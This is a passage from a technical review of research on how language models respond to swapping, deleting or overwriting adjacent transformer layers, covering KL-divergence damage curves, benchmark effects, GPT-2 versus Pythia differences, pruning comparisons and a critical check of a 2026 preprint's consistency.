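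With so many positions, sampling error is small. If relative accuracy were 80% and the positions were independent, the standard error would be 0.04 percentage points. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, so the true error is larger, but small bumps in a curve are still unlikely to be noise from the choice of text. They could come from chance differences in training, though. The survey has only one trained copy of each model, so it can't show how much the curve would vary if the developers retrained the model.

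The baseline for each swap is deleting the earlier layer of the pair. The survey also includes deleting the last layer, which is not the baseline for any swap.

Before the experiments, Lad and colleagues rewrote each model's weights to make its internal quantities easier to compare. They absorbed the learned scale and offset of each normalisation step into the weights that follow it. They also shifted the weights that produce each update so that its components average zero, and shifted the unembedding so that the logits average zero over the vocabulary.

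This preprocessing has no effect on the intact model's predictions, and it has no effect on swap damage either. The absorbed scale and offset move with their layer. Every layer subtracts the mean of its input in whatever order the layers run, so removing that mean earlier changes nothing. Adding the same constant to all logits leaves the softmax unchanged. (The argument about means doesn't carry over to Llama and Qwen, whose normalisation step doesn't subtract the mean.)

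### The first pair

Lad and colleagues plot the curves and describe them in words, but give no table of values. They report that deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, ruins the predictions of both GPT-2 and Pythia.

The ruined models produce distributions with very high entropy, rather than predicting one constant token everywhere. The difference affects how large the KL can get. If the damaged distribution is uniform over $V$ tokens, the KL is

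$$\ln V - H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the intact model's prediction. With 50,000 tokens and an entropy of 2 nats, that gives 8.8 nats. Now suppose the damaged model instead puts 99% of its probability on one irrelevant token and spreads the rest evenly. Each remaining token gets a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, and the KL is about 13.4 nats. A model that has lost nearly all information about the next token can thus have a lower KL than one that is confidently wrong, which is a good reason to plot entropy alongside it.

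Lad and colleagues' explanation that the first layer extends the embedding is most convincing for Pythia, because its layers run attention and the MLP in parallel. The first layer's MLP therefore doesn't receive the output of attention. It receives only the current token's embedding, to which Pythia adds no position information, so its output is the same whenever the same token occurs. One could compute this output once for each vocabulary entry, store the results in a table and add them to the original embeddings without changing the intact model's behaviour.

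GPT-2's first MLP does not depend on the current token alone. It runs after the first attention part, so its input already contains information from earlier tokens, and GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each embedding. Lad and colleagues (2024) accordingly limited their claim about the current token to Pythia's first MLP.

They also argue that a model without its first layer cannot use the immediate context and receives inputs unlike those it had in training. The claim about unfamiliar inputs is more convincing, because the second and later layers still have attention and can move information between tokens, even if they do it badly. The swap also suggests that unfamiliar inputs are the problem. In the order 2-1-3, both layers run before layer 3 and the model keeps all its attention parts, yet it still fails. Layer 2 receives raw embeddings, and layer 1 then receives embeddings that layer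 2 has already altered, so in Pythia layer 1's MLP can no longer act as a lookup table.

### The interior

Swaps away from the ends of the network do little damage. Lad and colleagues describe the middle layers as remarkably robust to both deletion and small changes in their order, and they note that earlier experiments on vision transformers gave similar results.

Within this region, swapping two neighbouring layers leads to a lower KL than deleting the earlier one in all the models, as the theory predicts for layers with small updates. Lad and colleagues make this comparison for intermediate layers only. Deleting the later layer might do less damage than the swap. The survey includes that deletion, but as the baseline for swapping the later layer with the one after it.

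A low average can hide severe damage to particular tokens. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that aggregating over many tokens may obscure effects on specific classes of them. For example, early layers that join the pieces of long words may matter a great deal for those words and very little for others. This averaging could matter most in the interior layers, where a swap that damages one rare kind of prediction would hardly change the average.

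### The last pair

Swapping the last two layers of a Pythia model does about as much damage as intervening on the first layer, and both interventions give predictions with very high entropy. GPT-2 models, however, largely keep their predictions when their last two layers are swapped.

Lad and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this. Later in the 2024 version, they write that removing the final layer or changing its position breaks the model, without exempting GPT-2. The passage that separates the families deserves more weight, because there they report the swap results directly, while in the later one they use them to support a general account of what final layers do.

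Lad and colleagues speculate that the first and last layers depend on their positions because they change the residual stream so much. This fits the algebra of swaps, in which larger updates give larger cross-terms. But it can't be the whole explanation, because their measurements show that MLP outputs grow and peak in the final layers of every model, including GPT-2, so something else must limit the damage there. The layers might respond less to each other's updates, or the unembedding might be less sensitive to the resulting error.

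### Benchmark scores

The survey also includes three tasks, whose scores extend it to Phi, Llama and Qwen. ARC-Easy is the set of science questions described earlier. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a short text. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage, which usually requires following the whole passage.

The scores follow a pattern similar to that of the KL curves. Lad and colleagues report that intervening on the first and last layers generally causes a catastrophic fall in scores, while intervening on intermediate layers does little harm. So newer models, as well as GPT-2 and Pythia, are fragile at the beginning, robust in the middle and generally fragile at the end. Lad and colleagues don't say whether GPT-2's tolerance of swapping its last pair carries over to its task scores.

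The appendix has two sets of benchmark curves, both captioned as results after layer swaps. One set presumably shows deletions, since the text introduces the curves as results for layer-wise interventions. Because the captions don't distinguish the two sets, the curves are weak evidence on whether swaps reduce performance less than deletions in the three additional families.

A collapse also looks different from task to task. Random guessing scores about 25% on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, which are multiple-choice, but close to zero on LAMBADA, where the model chooses from its whole vocabulary. A model that starts at 30% on a multiple-choice task can lose only five points before it reaches chance, so its curve would look nearly flat even if a swap destroyed its ability to do the task. LAMBADA should be the more sensitive test, because scores can fall almost to zero and the model has to predict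 one exact word rather than rank four options.

Lad and colleagues plot the scores against relative depth, which puts models with different numbers of layers on one axis. But the first pair covers about a sixth of GPT-2 Small and only a twenty-fourth of GPT-2 XL, so if only that pair were fragile in both models, the fragile region would look four times as wide in GPT-2 Small.

### What "72–95% of accuracy" refers to

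In the abstract of the survey's 2024 version, Lad and colleagues write that deletions and swaps "retain 72-95% of the original model's prediction accuracy" without fine-tuning. The abstract of the other version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, gives the same range for "top-1 prediction accuracy". Neither abstract specifies which layers, models or interventions produced the range, and it doesn't appear in the 2024 version's section on the swap and deletion results.

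The range probably refers to relative accuracy, which Lad and colleagues plot for these interventions, although the wording suggests a share of the original model's correct predictions. If it is relative accuracy, the altered models change between 5% and 28% of their top predictions.

It is also unclear which depths the 72–95% range covers. If it is a range over individual interventions, it can't include the first layer, where the damage is catastrophic, or the last pair in Pythia. It would then have to describe the interior layers, perhaps along with the last pair in GPT-2.

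If the range is made up of averages, one for each model, it could cover swaps at every depth. Suppose that swapping the first pair of layers in GPT-2 Small leaves no agreement and each of the other ten swaps leaves 95%. The average over all eleven is 86%, well inside the range. If a 24-layer Pythia model has no agreement after the first and last swaps and 80% after each of the other 21, its average is 73%. These invented values show that a model's average can be fairly high even when the swaps at one or both ends leave no agreement.

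The 2024 sentence also gives a single range for deletions and swaps together. Interior deletions do more damage than swaps, so the lower end of the range might come from deletions and the upper end from swaps. Or the range might reflect differences between models, or between depths within one model.

So the range can't be used as a measure of the damage from an adjacent swap at any given depth, and it would be wrong to say that a language model keeps at least 72% of its accuracy whichever neighbouring layers are swapped. The curves alone support the claim that many interior interventions leave most top predictions intact.

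The range also should not be applied to benchmark scores, because a model can keep much of its accuracy by guessing. On a task with four options, a model that starts at 60% and then guesses at random scores 25%, which is 42% of its original accuracy. A model that retains 72% of its accuracy scores 43%, so it keeps only about half of its original margin over chance.

### Are models with more layers more robust?

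The 2024 abstract also contains the claim that models with more layers are more robust. The 2025 abstract leaves it out.

The models in the survey make this hard to test. The four Pythia models have only two layer counts, 24 and 32. The GPT-2 models range from 12 to 48 layers, but total parameters grow twelvefold over that range, and each layer becomes about three times as large. Combining the families doesn't help, because the two deepest models with KL curves are both GPT-2 models, and the families differ in many other ways.

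Even if the pattern holds, it may only mean that each layer of a deeper model does a smaller share of the computation. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48. If both models made the same total change to the residual stream and divided it evenly among their layers, each update in GPT-2 XL would be a quarter as large. Deleting a layer would then cause about a quarter of the error, and swapping two layers about a sixteenth. KL grows roughly with the square of the error, so it would fall by a factor of about 16 for deletions and about 256 for swaps.

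A fairer comparison would disturb the same fraction of each model. Swapping two neighbouring layers in GPT-2 Small corresponds to swapping two neighbouring groups of four layers in GPT-2 XL. That reverses the order of $4 \times 4 = 16$ pairs, each with a sixteenth of the error, so the total could be as large as in the smaller model. If the group swap did much less damage in GPT-2 XL, the model's depth would provide some robustness beyond the effect of dividing the work more finely. The survey only swaps single layers, so it can't separate these two effects.

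Averaging can also make a deeper model look more robust even when interior swaps do the same damage in both models. With the invented figures from before, 0% agreement after the first swap and 95% after every other, the average is 86% for GPT-2 Small and 93% for GPT-2 XL, because the one bad swap is a smaller share of the swaps in GPT-2 XL.

In their discussion of limitations, Lad and colleagues are more cautious than in their 2024 abstract. They list a greater number of layers as one of several possible causes of the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia, and say the study doesn't identify which is responsible.

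### Why GPT-2 withstands more than Pythia

Lad and colleagues propose two reasons for GPT-2's greater robustness. One is that OpenAI trained it with dropout, a technique that sets randomly chosen components of the network's activity to zero at each training step. Because any component may be missing, training favours storing information redundantly. This explanation is plausible, but ordinary dropout removes scattered components, not whole layers, and never changes the order of layers, so the model would have to generalise from one kind of damage to another.

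Their other reason is that GPT-2 has fewer parameters per layer, so deleting a layer removes less of the model. This can't directly explain a difference in swap damage, because a swap removes no parameters. Larger layers might make larger updates, or updates that depend more on one another, but that would need separate evidence. The generalisation also has exceptions, since GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL have bigger layers than Pythia 410M.

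Two models in the survey, GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M, have layers of practically the same size, so comparing them removes layer size as a factor. Both have 24 layers and a residual stream with 1,024 components. Pythia has 55 million more parameters in total, mainly because it has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the extra matrix has about 51 million parameters.

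| | GPT-2 Medium | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 24 |
| Components in the residual stream | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Dropout in training | Yes | No |
| Attention and MLP | In sequence | In parallel |
| Position information | Vectors added to the embedding | Rotations inside the attention of each layer |
| Embedding and unembedding | One shared matrix | Separate matrices |
| Training text | Web pages | The Pile |

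Lad and colleagues describe the contrast at the last pair as one between the families and don't single out any model. If it holds for these two, neither the number of layers nor their size can be the cause. That would leave five differences in the table, which the survey can't separate because they all change together.

Garcia found a similar gap between the families with replacement, which overwrites one layer with a copy of another. He compared GPT-2 Medium with Pythia-1.4B, which also has 24 layers, though much larger ones. The least harmful replacement in GPT-2 Medium involved layers 4 and 5 and gave a KL of 0.036. In Pythia-1.4B it involved layers 11 and 13 and gave 0.096, or 2.7 times as much. In both models, the most interchangeable layers were in the middle (3 to 12 in GPT-2 Medium and 7 to 17 in Pythia-1.4B, counting from 0) and the layers at both ends were highly specialised.

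Garcia suggests that the models' position encodings may be responsible. GPT-2 adds position vectors once, at the input, so its middle layers could operate on representations that depend little on position. Pythia uses rotary encodings, which in every layer rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on their position. He reasons that this may lead layers to develop more position-specific computations, which would make swapping them more damaging.

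Evidence from other models weakens this explanation. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) found that Pythia-6.9B was less robust to changes than Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, especially to changes in layer order. All three models use rotary encodings and have 32 layers and roughly seven billion parameters, so these shared features can't account for Pythia's weakness in this comparison. They might still contribute to the gap between Pythia and GPT-2, and the experiments weren't limited to adjacent swaps. But rotary encodings alone evidently don't make a model as fragile as Pythia.

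Pythia's parallel design remains a possible explanation in both comparisons, since Llama 2 and Mistral, like GPT-2, run attention and then the MLP. Lad and colleagues mention structural differences in attention and MLP as a possible cause but don't explain how they would have an effect. Swaps may separate parts in Pythia that they keep together in GPT-2. In GPT-2, a layer's MLP receives the output of the attention in the same layer, and a swap moves the two together. In Pythia, the first MLP that can use a layer's attention output is in the next layer. Swapping layers 3 and 4 puts layer 4's MLP ahead of layer 3's attention, so that MLP can no longer use the attention's output.

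During training, the MLP in Pythia's last layer could always process the attention output of the layer before it. After the last two layers are swapped, no later MLP remains to process that output, so it goes straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding. In GPT-2, each of the last two MLPs still processes its own layer's attention output. This difference would explain why the families differ so sharply at the last pair, but that is a conjecture the survey doesn't test. Testing it directly would require training two models that differ only in whether attention and MLP run in parallel, then swapping the last two layers in each.

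Training data is the other possible cause that neither comparison rules out. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, compared with roughly 300 billion for Pythia, and the texts also differed. Testing on the Pile is a less likely cause of GPT-2's advantage. Pythia was trained on the Pile and GPT-2 wasn't, so GPT-2 should be less certain of its predictions on that text. Less certain predictions are easier to change, which should, if anything, make GPT-2 look less robust.

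Of the models in the survey, Phi 1 and Phi 1.5 come closest to isolating the effect of training data. They have the same size and number of layers, but Microsoft trained Phi 1 mainly on code and Phi 1.5 mostly on synthetic textbook-style text. Both models appear only in the benchmark curves, not the KL curves, but a model trained on code probably starts with lower scores on everyday English tasks, so its scores have less room to fall after a swap.

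## Swapping, deleting and overwriting layers in models up to 8 billion parameters

Lad and colleagues published only plots, but Garcia gives numbers for individual pairs of layers in thirteen models, the largest of which are Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For those two and Pythia-1.4B, he reports which swap did the least damage. In all thirteen models, he also measured replacement, which tests whether one layer can perform another's function.

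### Replacement

Replacement overwrites one layer with a copy of another. In a five-layer model, overwriting layer 4 with layer 3 gives the order 1-2-3-3-5, and overwriting layer 3 with layer 4 gives 1-2-4-4-5. Garcia measures the KL divergence for both and keeps the larger:

$$d_{\text{repl}}(i,j) = \max\big\{\mathrm{KL}(M \,\|\, M_{i \leftarrow j}),\ \mathrm{KL}(M \,\|\, M_{j \leftarrow i})\big\},$$

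where $M$ is the intact model and $M_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the model with layer $i$ overwritten by a copy of layer $j$. A pair scores low only if each layer can stand in for the other.

A swap needs only one measurement, so using the worse of two measurements for replacement biases the comparison slightly against it. This bias should be small when the updates are small, because the errors from the two directions of replacement then have the same length to leading order. One direction adds $g_j - g_i$ to the residual stream, and the other adds $g_i - g_j$.

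### The models and prompts

| Model | Layers | Pairs tested | Prompts × tokens | Lowest replacement KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 11 adjacent | 100 × 128 | 0.099 (3↔4) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | all 276 | 100 × 128 | 0.036 (4↔5) |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 35 adjacent | 100 × 128 | 0.017 (4↔5) |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 47 adjacent | 100 × 128 | 0.020 (2↔3) |
| OPT-350M | 24 | 23 adjacent | 100 × 128 | 0.036 (8↔9) |
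| BLOOM-560M | 24 | 23 adjacent | 100 × 128 | 0.017 (8↔9) |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 24 | 23 adjacent | 100 × 128 | 0.019 (8↔9) |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 adjacent | 100 × 128 | 0.778 (1↔2) |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 23 adjacent | 100 × 128 | 0.137 (20↔21) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 66, up to 3 apart | 100 × 128 | 0.096 (11↔13) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 31 adjacent | 100 × 128 | 0.055 (14↔15) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 102, up to 3 apart | 500 × 128 | 0.171 (15↔17) |
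| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 adjacent | 100 × 64 | 0.005 (11↔12) |

OPT is an older model family from Meta, and BLOOM comes from the BigScience collaboration. Layer numbers start from 0, so 25↔26 means the 26th and 27th layers.

The rows are not a ranking of models, because a minimum over 276 pairs is more likely to be low than a minimum over 11, and some of the lowest pairs are not adjacent. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the lowest adjacent pair is 9↔10 at 0.107, slightly above the 0.096 for 11↔13.

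The measured damage also depends on the prompts. Garcia first tested Qwen3-8B on 200 prompts of 64 tokens, and the lowest swap damage was 0.018 nats. On 500 prompts of 128 tokens, it was 0.056 nats, about three times as much. Using more prompts reduces noise but doesn't shift the expected value, so the increase probably comes from the longer prompts or a different mix of text. Llama-3.1-8B has only been measured on the shorter prompts, so its damage may look lower relative to Qwen3-8B's than it would if both models were measured on the same prompts.

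The position of the minimum can depend on the kind of text used. In GPT-2 Medium, the adjacent replacement that does the least damage is 4↔5 on a set that includes code, dialogue and poetry, but 1↔2 on 500 extracts from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The ranking of all 23 neighbouring pairs hardly changes between the two sets (rank correlation of at least 0.92), so the broad regions of a curve are more trustworthy than the exact position of its lowest point.

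### Where swaps do the least damage

| Model | Least damaging swap | KL (nats) | Relative depth | Tested pairs below 0.05 | Tested pairs below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 19↔20 | 0.023 | 83% | 14 of 66 | 19 of 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25↔26 | 0.056 | 72% | 0 of 102 | 18 of 102 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25↔26 | 0.001 | 81% | 26 or 31 of 31 | 31 of 31 |

Relative depth here is the share of layers before the boundary between the two swapped layers. For the 25↔26 swap in Llama-3.1-8B, it is 26 of 32.

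All three KL values are small. Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation between the intact and swapped predictions to at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is about 0.02 for the Llama swap, 0.11 for the Pythia swap and 0.17 for the Qwen swap. The Llama value may be partly rounding error. Garcia ran both 8B models in bfloat16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. If the logits were also in that format, those near 20 would be rounded to multiples of 0.125, and this rounding alone could contribute a KL on the order of 0.001.

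Swap damage is lowest well past the centre of each model, at between 72% and 83% of the depth. In Qwen3-8B, the four least damaging swaps (25↔26, 28↔29, 26↔27 and 27↔28) all lie between 72% and 81%, so the result does not depend on a single pair. The fifth, 20↔21, is at 58%. In Llama-3.1-8B, damage is lowest across layers 22 to 26. The middle layers are more robust than the two ends, but the damage curve is not symmetrical about the halfway point.

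The growing residual stream would produce roughly this kind of late minimum. But the evidence comes from only three models, and GPT-2 may not follow the pattern. Garcia says that the least damaging swap and the least damaging replacement in GPT-2 do about the same damage, around 0.036 nats in GPT-2 Medium, where that replacement is at only 21% of the depth.

Because the minimum comes so late, damage must also rise very steeply at the end of some models. Lad and colleagues found that swapping the last two layers of a Pythia model ruins its predictions. In Pythia-1.4B that swap is 22↔23, three positions after the least damaging one.

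For the first layers, the Llama-3.1-8B result is hard to reconcile with the earlier survey. If all 31 swaps do less than 0.10 nats of damage, so does swapping the first pair. In the survey, that swap ruined GPT-2 and Pythia, and newer models, including Llama 3.2, were generally fragile at the start too. Early layers clearly matter in Llama-3.1-8B as well, since deleting layer 2 raises its perplexity by 24% and deleting layers 2, 3 and 5 together raises it by 490%. Its first two layers may really be interchangeable, but Garcia doesn't discuss the conflict, and the value for 0↔1 should be checked before anyone builds on the result.

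He also gives inconsistent counts of the Llama swaps below 0.05, with 31 in a table and 26 in the note beneath it. The count of 26 can't be right if his other results are correct. He reports that 27 of the 31 replacements are below 0.05 and that the swap does less damage than the replacement for every pair, so at least 27 swaps must be below 0.05.

He writes in an appendix that 18 adjacent pairs in Qwen3-8B are below 0.10, all in layers 15 to 30. Those sixteen layers contain only fifteen adjacent pairs, so either some of the 18 are outside that range or some are not adjacent. Either way, swaps near both ends of Qwen3-8B do more damage than swaps just past its centre.

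### Layers that can change places but not stand in for each other

In Qwen3-8B, replacement does much more damage than swapping. None of the 102 tested pairs has a replacement KL below 0.10. For layers 25 and 26, the KL is 0.056 nats after the swap and 0.334 after the replacement, about six times as much. Since KL grows with the square of a small shift in the logits, the replacement shifts them roughly 2.4 times as far as the swap does.

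In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping and replacement both do little damage. The replacement KL is below 0.05 for 27 of 31 pairs and larger for a few pairs near the ends. On average, the swap KL is 30% of the replacement KL.

Replacing a layer does the least damage at 38% of the depth in Llama-3.1-8B, 46% in Qwen3-8B and 52% in Pythia-1.4B, in each case much earlier than the least damaging swap. So the same model's redundant layers can be in the middle by one test and three quarters of the way up by the other.

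The earlier example of two independent layers, where $A$ doubles the first component of the stream and $B$ the second, shows how swapping layers can be harmless even when overwriting one with the other is not. Both orders take $(1,1)$ to $(2,2)$, but if a copy of $A$ overwrites $B$, the first component doubles twice and the result is $(4,1)$. The layers do different work and both are needed, but their order doesn't matter.

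Garcia interprets Qwen3-8B in a similar way, suggesting that its layers have developed specialised roles that a copy of another layer can't fill, while neighbours can still be reordered with little damage. The measurements are consistent with that, but they would look the same if one of the two updates were large and the other small. Suppose that $A$'s update is 1% as long as the stream and $B$'s is 30%. The cross-terms are then of the order of $0.01 \times 0.30$, or 0.3% of the stream, so the swap does little damage. Replacing either layer with a copy of the other causes an error of about 30%, because the updates differ in size. Telling these cases apart would require knowing the sizes of the updates, or deleting each layer of the pair and measuring the damage on the same prompts.

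Calvo González and colleagues ran neighbouring layers of Llama 2 7B in parallel, which gives some independent evidence from a different model. This made the model 1.19 times as fast and lowered average benchmark accuracy by only 1.5%. Repeating the test on Qwen3-8B would be useful, since the effects of swapping and replacing layers differ most there.

Low replacement damage is easy to misread as well. Garcia says that layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium compute approximately the same function, because overwriting either with the other costs only 0.036 nats. His perplexity measurements suggest otherwise:

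| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 19.19 |
| Delete layer 4 | 20.26 |
| Overwrite layer 4 with layer 5 | 20.25 |
| Delete layer 5 | 20.17 |
| Overwrite layer 5 with layer 4 | 20.45 |

Putting layer 5 in layer 4's place is no better than deleting layer 4, and putting layer 4 in layer 5's place is worse than deleting layer 5. If the two layers computed nearly the same update, a copy of one would restore most of what deleting the other removes. Replacing either layer therefore seems to do little damage mainly because their updates are small.

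Llama-3.1-8B might be different. Deleting layer 11 raises its perplexity from 8.31 to 9.07, a rise in loss of 0.088 nats, while the replacement KL for layers 11 and 12 is only 0.005, which would fit the two layers making very similar updates. But the perplexities come from WikiText-2 and the KL from short prompts, and KL is not the same as a rise in loss, so this comparison is only a lead to follow up.

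It is also unclear why Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B differ so much. Garcia doubts that the amount of training explains it, since Qwen3-8B was trained on about 36 trillion tokens and Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion, and he would expect more training to produce more redundancy. He suggests that the cause is instead the design of the attention layers, in particular how many attention heads share one set of keys and values. But he also reports that TinyLlama-1.1B, which has the same ratio of heads to key-value sets that he gives for Qwen3-8B, behaves like Llama-3.1-8B. The models also differ in that Alibaba had already tuned the Qwen3-8B checkpoint for chat, while the Llama checkpoint is the base model. Garcia doesn't discuss this difference.

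### Does swap damage predict deletion damage?

Garcia argues that swap damage can show which layers a model doesn't need. If swapping two layers does little damage, he reasons, each layer's update hardly depends on the other's, so the pair's output is approximately $x + g_i(x) + g_j(x)$. Removing the weaker layer should then have a limited effect.

The argument has a gap at each step. Low swap damage means that the two cross-terms nearly cancel, which can happen even when both are large, as with the two rotations in the earlier example. And if the updates are independent, deleting one still removes all of its contribution. In the doubling example, deletion loses half of the useful work, although swapping does no damage. Garcia says that the link has no formal guarantee and rests on experiments.

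In his first experiment, he measured the damage from deleting each layer in a neighbouring pair and took the smaller of the two values. He then calculated the rank correlation between this value and the pair's score. A rank correlation of 1 means that both measures put the pairs in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Swap damage | Replacement damage |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.48 | 0.64 |
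| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.78 |

In both models, replacement predicts deletion damage better than swapping does. Both correlations could come largely from the difference between layers near the ends of the network and the rest. Suppose that, of the 23 neighbouring pairs in Pythia-1.4B, the four nearest the ends do the most damage on both measures and the other nineteen are in random order. The expected rank correlation is still 0.43, almost as high as the 0.48 observed for swaps. The first and last layers are already known to be important, so a useful score must rank the layers in between, and a correlation over the whole network doesn't show whether it can.

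The sample is small too. With 23 pairs, a 95% interval around 0.48 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, even if one ignores that neighbouring pairs share a layer. Garcia measured deletion damage on 20 text samples for Pythia-1.4B and 10 for Qwen3-8B.

For GPT-2 Medium, he calculated the correlation between replacement damage and deletion damage over all 276 pairs and found −0.23. He interprets this as a sign that deleting from pairs with low replacement damage does less harm. A negative correlation between damage scores means the opposite, unless he reversed one of the rankings without saying so.

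The second experiment is more practical. Garcia chose layers by each score, deleted them and measured perplexity on 5,000 words of WikiText-2. He also made a random choice and ran SLEB, an existing pruning method, in a version that tests the remaining layers again on sample text after every deletion. These are the results for three deleted layers:

| Layers chosen by | Qwen3-8B: layers | Qwen3-8B: rise in perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B: layers | Llama-3.1-8B: rise in perplexity |
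|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap damage | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% | 24, 25, 26 | 40.3% |
| Replacement damage | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1% | 9, 10, 11 | 39.1% |
| Random choice | 10, 20, 25 | 17.2% | 14, 19, 22 | 40.4% |
| SLEB | 17, 18, 19 | 11.2% | 10, 11, 25 | 28.3% |

The Qwen3-8B result is the preprint's main practical claim, since choosing layers by swap damage raised perplexity less than a quarter as much as choosing them by replacement damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two scores tied with a random choice when three layers were chosen, so neither helped. With five layers, choosing by either score raised perplexity by about 85%, compared with 142% for a random choice. Much of the contrast in Qwen3-8B comes from how badly the replacement score did, because a random choice came much closer to the swap score than to the replacement score, although a single random choice is a weak baseline.

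In Qwen3-8B, the replacement score has the higher correlation with deletion damage, yet it picks poor layers to delete. This is possible because the correlation covers every pair, while the choice depends only on the pairs with the lowest scores. But the layers Garcia deleted don't follow from his published scores. His stated rule gives each layer the score of its best pair and deletes the layer with the lowest score first. Under the swap score, that should be layer 25 or 26, since 25↔26 is the least damaging swap, but he deleted layer 17, which isn't in any of the five least damaging pairs. Under the replacement score, it should be layer 15 or 17, but he deleted layer 32. If the rule counts only neighbours as partners, that might explain layer 32 but not layer 17. He may have chosen the layers using the earlier set of prompts, although he says the ranking of pairs stayed the same.

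In choosing layers 15, 17 and 20, he also limited the candidates to layers 15 to 21, which he describes as a region of similar layers. This limit did not come from the swap score, and the lowest swap damage is further up. Without the limit, and with the deleted layers spread out, the swap score led to layers 17, 21 and 26 and a rise of 15.3%. That is still far less than 48.1%, but close to the 17.2% from the random choice.

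In Llama-3.1-8B, the swap scores selected layer 25 for the first deletion and the replacement scores selected layer 11. Each deletion raised perplexity by 9.2%, compared with 20.2% for a randomly chosen layer, which happened to be the early layer 3. Problems began with the second and third deletions. Both scores led to the removal of three consecutive layers, despite Garcia's own default of never deleting neighbours. SLEB chose two layers from around a third of the depth and one from the later region, and did much better. A score for one pair in an otherwise intact model can't show how deletions will combine. Swapping layer 24 with 25 and then 25 with 26 might do almost no damage, but deleting all three layers would still remove three updates.

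Deleting three layers from Pythia-1.4B raised perplexity by 62% with the swap score, again less than with the replacement score (172%). With five layers deleted, perplexity rose by 378% with the swap score but by 187% with Block Influence, a simple score of how much each layer changes the direction of the residual stream.

Perplexity can understate the damage from deleting a layer. Deleting only layer 17 from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 2.5%, but accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, fell from 66.2% to 49.6%. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell much less, from 74.6% to 71.4%. Each score comes from 500 examples, so the LAMBADA drop is too large to be chance.

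### How reliable the preprint is

Garcia is the only author of the preprint, which appeared in May 2026. *Layer Equivalence Is Not a Property of Layers Alone* (Garcia, 2026) has the same abstract under a different title.

Several other details are inconsistent. For neighbouring pairs in Qwen3-8B, he gives the average ratio of swap KL to replacement KL as 0.37 in one appendix and 0.49 in another. A table lists three pairs in Pythia-1.4B with a replacement KL below 0.10, yet the second-best pair in his ranking has a KL of 0.107. In one place he describes the last layer of GPT-2 Medium as similar to its neighbour, and in another as more than 2.0 nats from every other layer.

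Garcia never chose layers for Mistral-7B by replacement damage, yet he counts it with Llama-3.1-8B as a model where swap damage and replacement damage are equally good guides to which layers to delete. The row labelled as replacement repeats the perplexities from the swap-guided choice, as he states in a note, so the two results had to tie. Llama-3.1-8B is the only 8B model in which he actually found a tie.

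None of this changes the basic finding that swaps and replacements can give very different results for the same pair. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen3-8B, the results differ by a factor of several, much more than the sampling error, which is about 5% for the best Qwen swaps. Garcia also trained small models from scratch in which neighbouring layers show the same pattern. The evidence that the minimum comes late is reasonably strong for Qwen3-8B, where four of the five best pairs are late, and weaker for the other two models. The exact counts, the low damage at Llama-3.1-8B's first pair and the pruning comparison in Qwen3-8B need an independent check. Garcia has published his code and results, and he reports that measuring all 102 Qwen3-8B pairs takes about seven minutes on one Google TPU.

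## Training experiments: when the damage curve forms and what alters it

All the damage curves described so far come from fully trained models. An untrained model can't have such a curve, because its random weights give every token nearly equal probability, and swapping two of its layers leaves those probabilities nearly equal. The curve must therefore form during training, and a different way of training might produce a different curve.

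### Pythia from random weights to the finished model

EleutherAI released copies of the Pythia models saved at many points in training. Garcia used 32 prompts of 128 tokens to measure swaps and replacements in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B at step 0 (random weights), at steps 1,000, 16,000 and 64,000, and at step 143,000, the end of training. Both models have 24 layers, so each has 23 neighbouring pairs. For each pair, he subtracted the KL after the swap from the KL after the replacement.

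| Replacement KL minus swap KL (nats) | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring pairs, step 0, mean | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Neighbouring pairs, step 143,000, mean | 0.263 | 0.403 |
| Neighbouring pairs, step 143,000, median | 0.148 | 0.067 |
| Neighbouring pairs, step 143,000, largest | 1.96 | 2.36 |
| Pairs up to 3 apart, step 0, mean | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| Pairs up to 3 apart, step 1,000, mean | 0.014 | −0.005 |
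| Pairs up to 3 apart, step 143,000, mean | 0.329 | 0.347 |

The gap in the wider set of pairs was still close to zero at step 1,000, after Pythia had processed about 2 billion of its 300 billion training tokens, so nearly all of it developed after the first 1% of training. Garcia gives no values for steps 16,000 and 64,000, so the gap could have begun to form at any point in a long stretch of training.

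Garcia reports only the difference between the replacement KL and the swap KL at each step, not the two values themselves, so we can't tell from the growing gap how swap damage changed. A final gap of 0.403 could come from a replacement KL of roughly 0.45 and a swap KL of 0.05, or from roughly 1.40 and 1.00. A larger gap also doesn't mean that swaps became milder relative to replacements. If the swap KL rose from 0.010 to 0.115 while the replacement KL rose from 0.044 to 0.518, the gap would grow from 0.034 to 0.403, but the swap would do just under a quarter of the replacement's damage both times.

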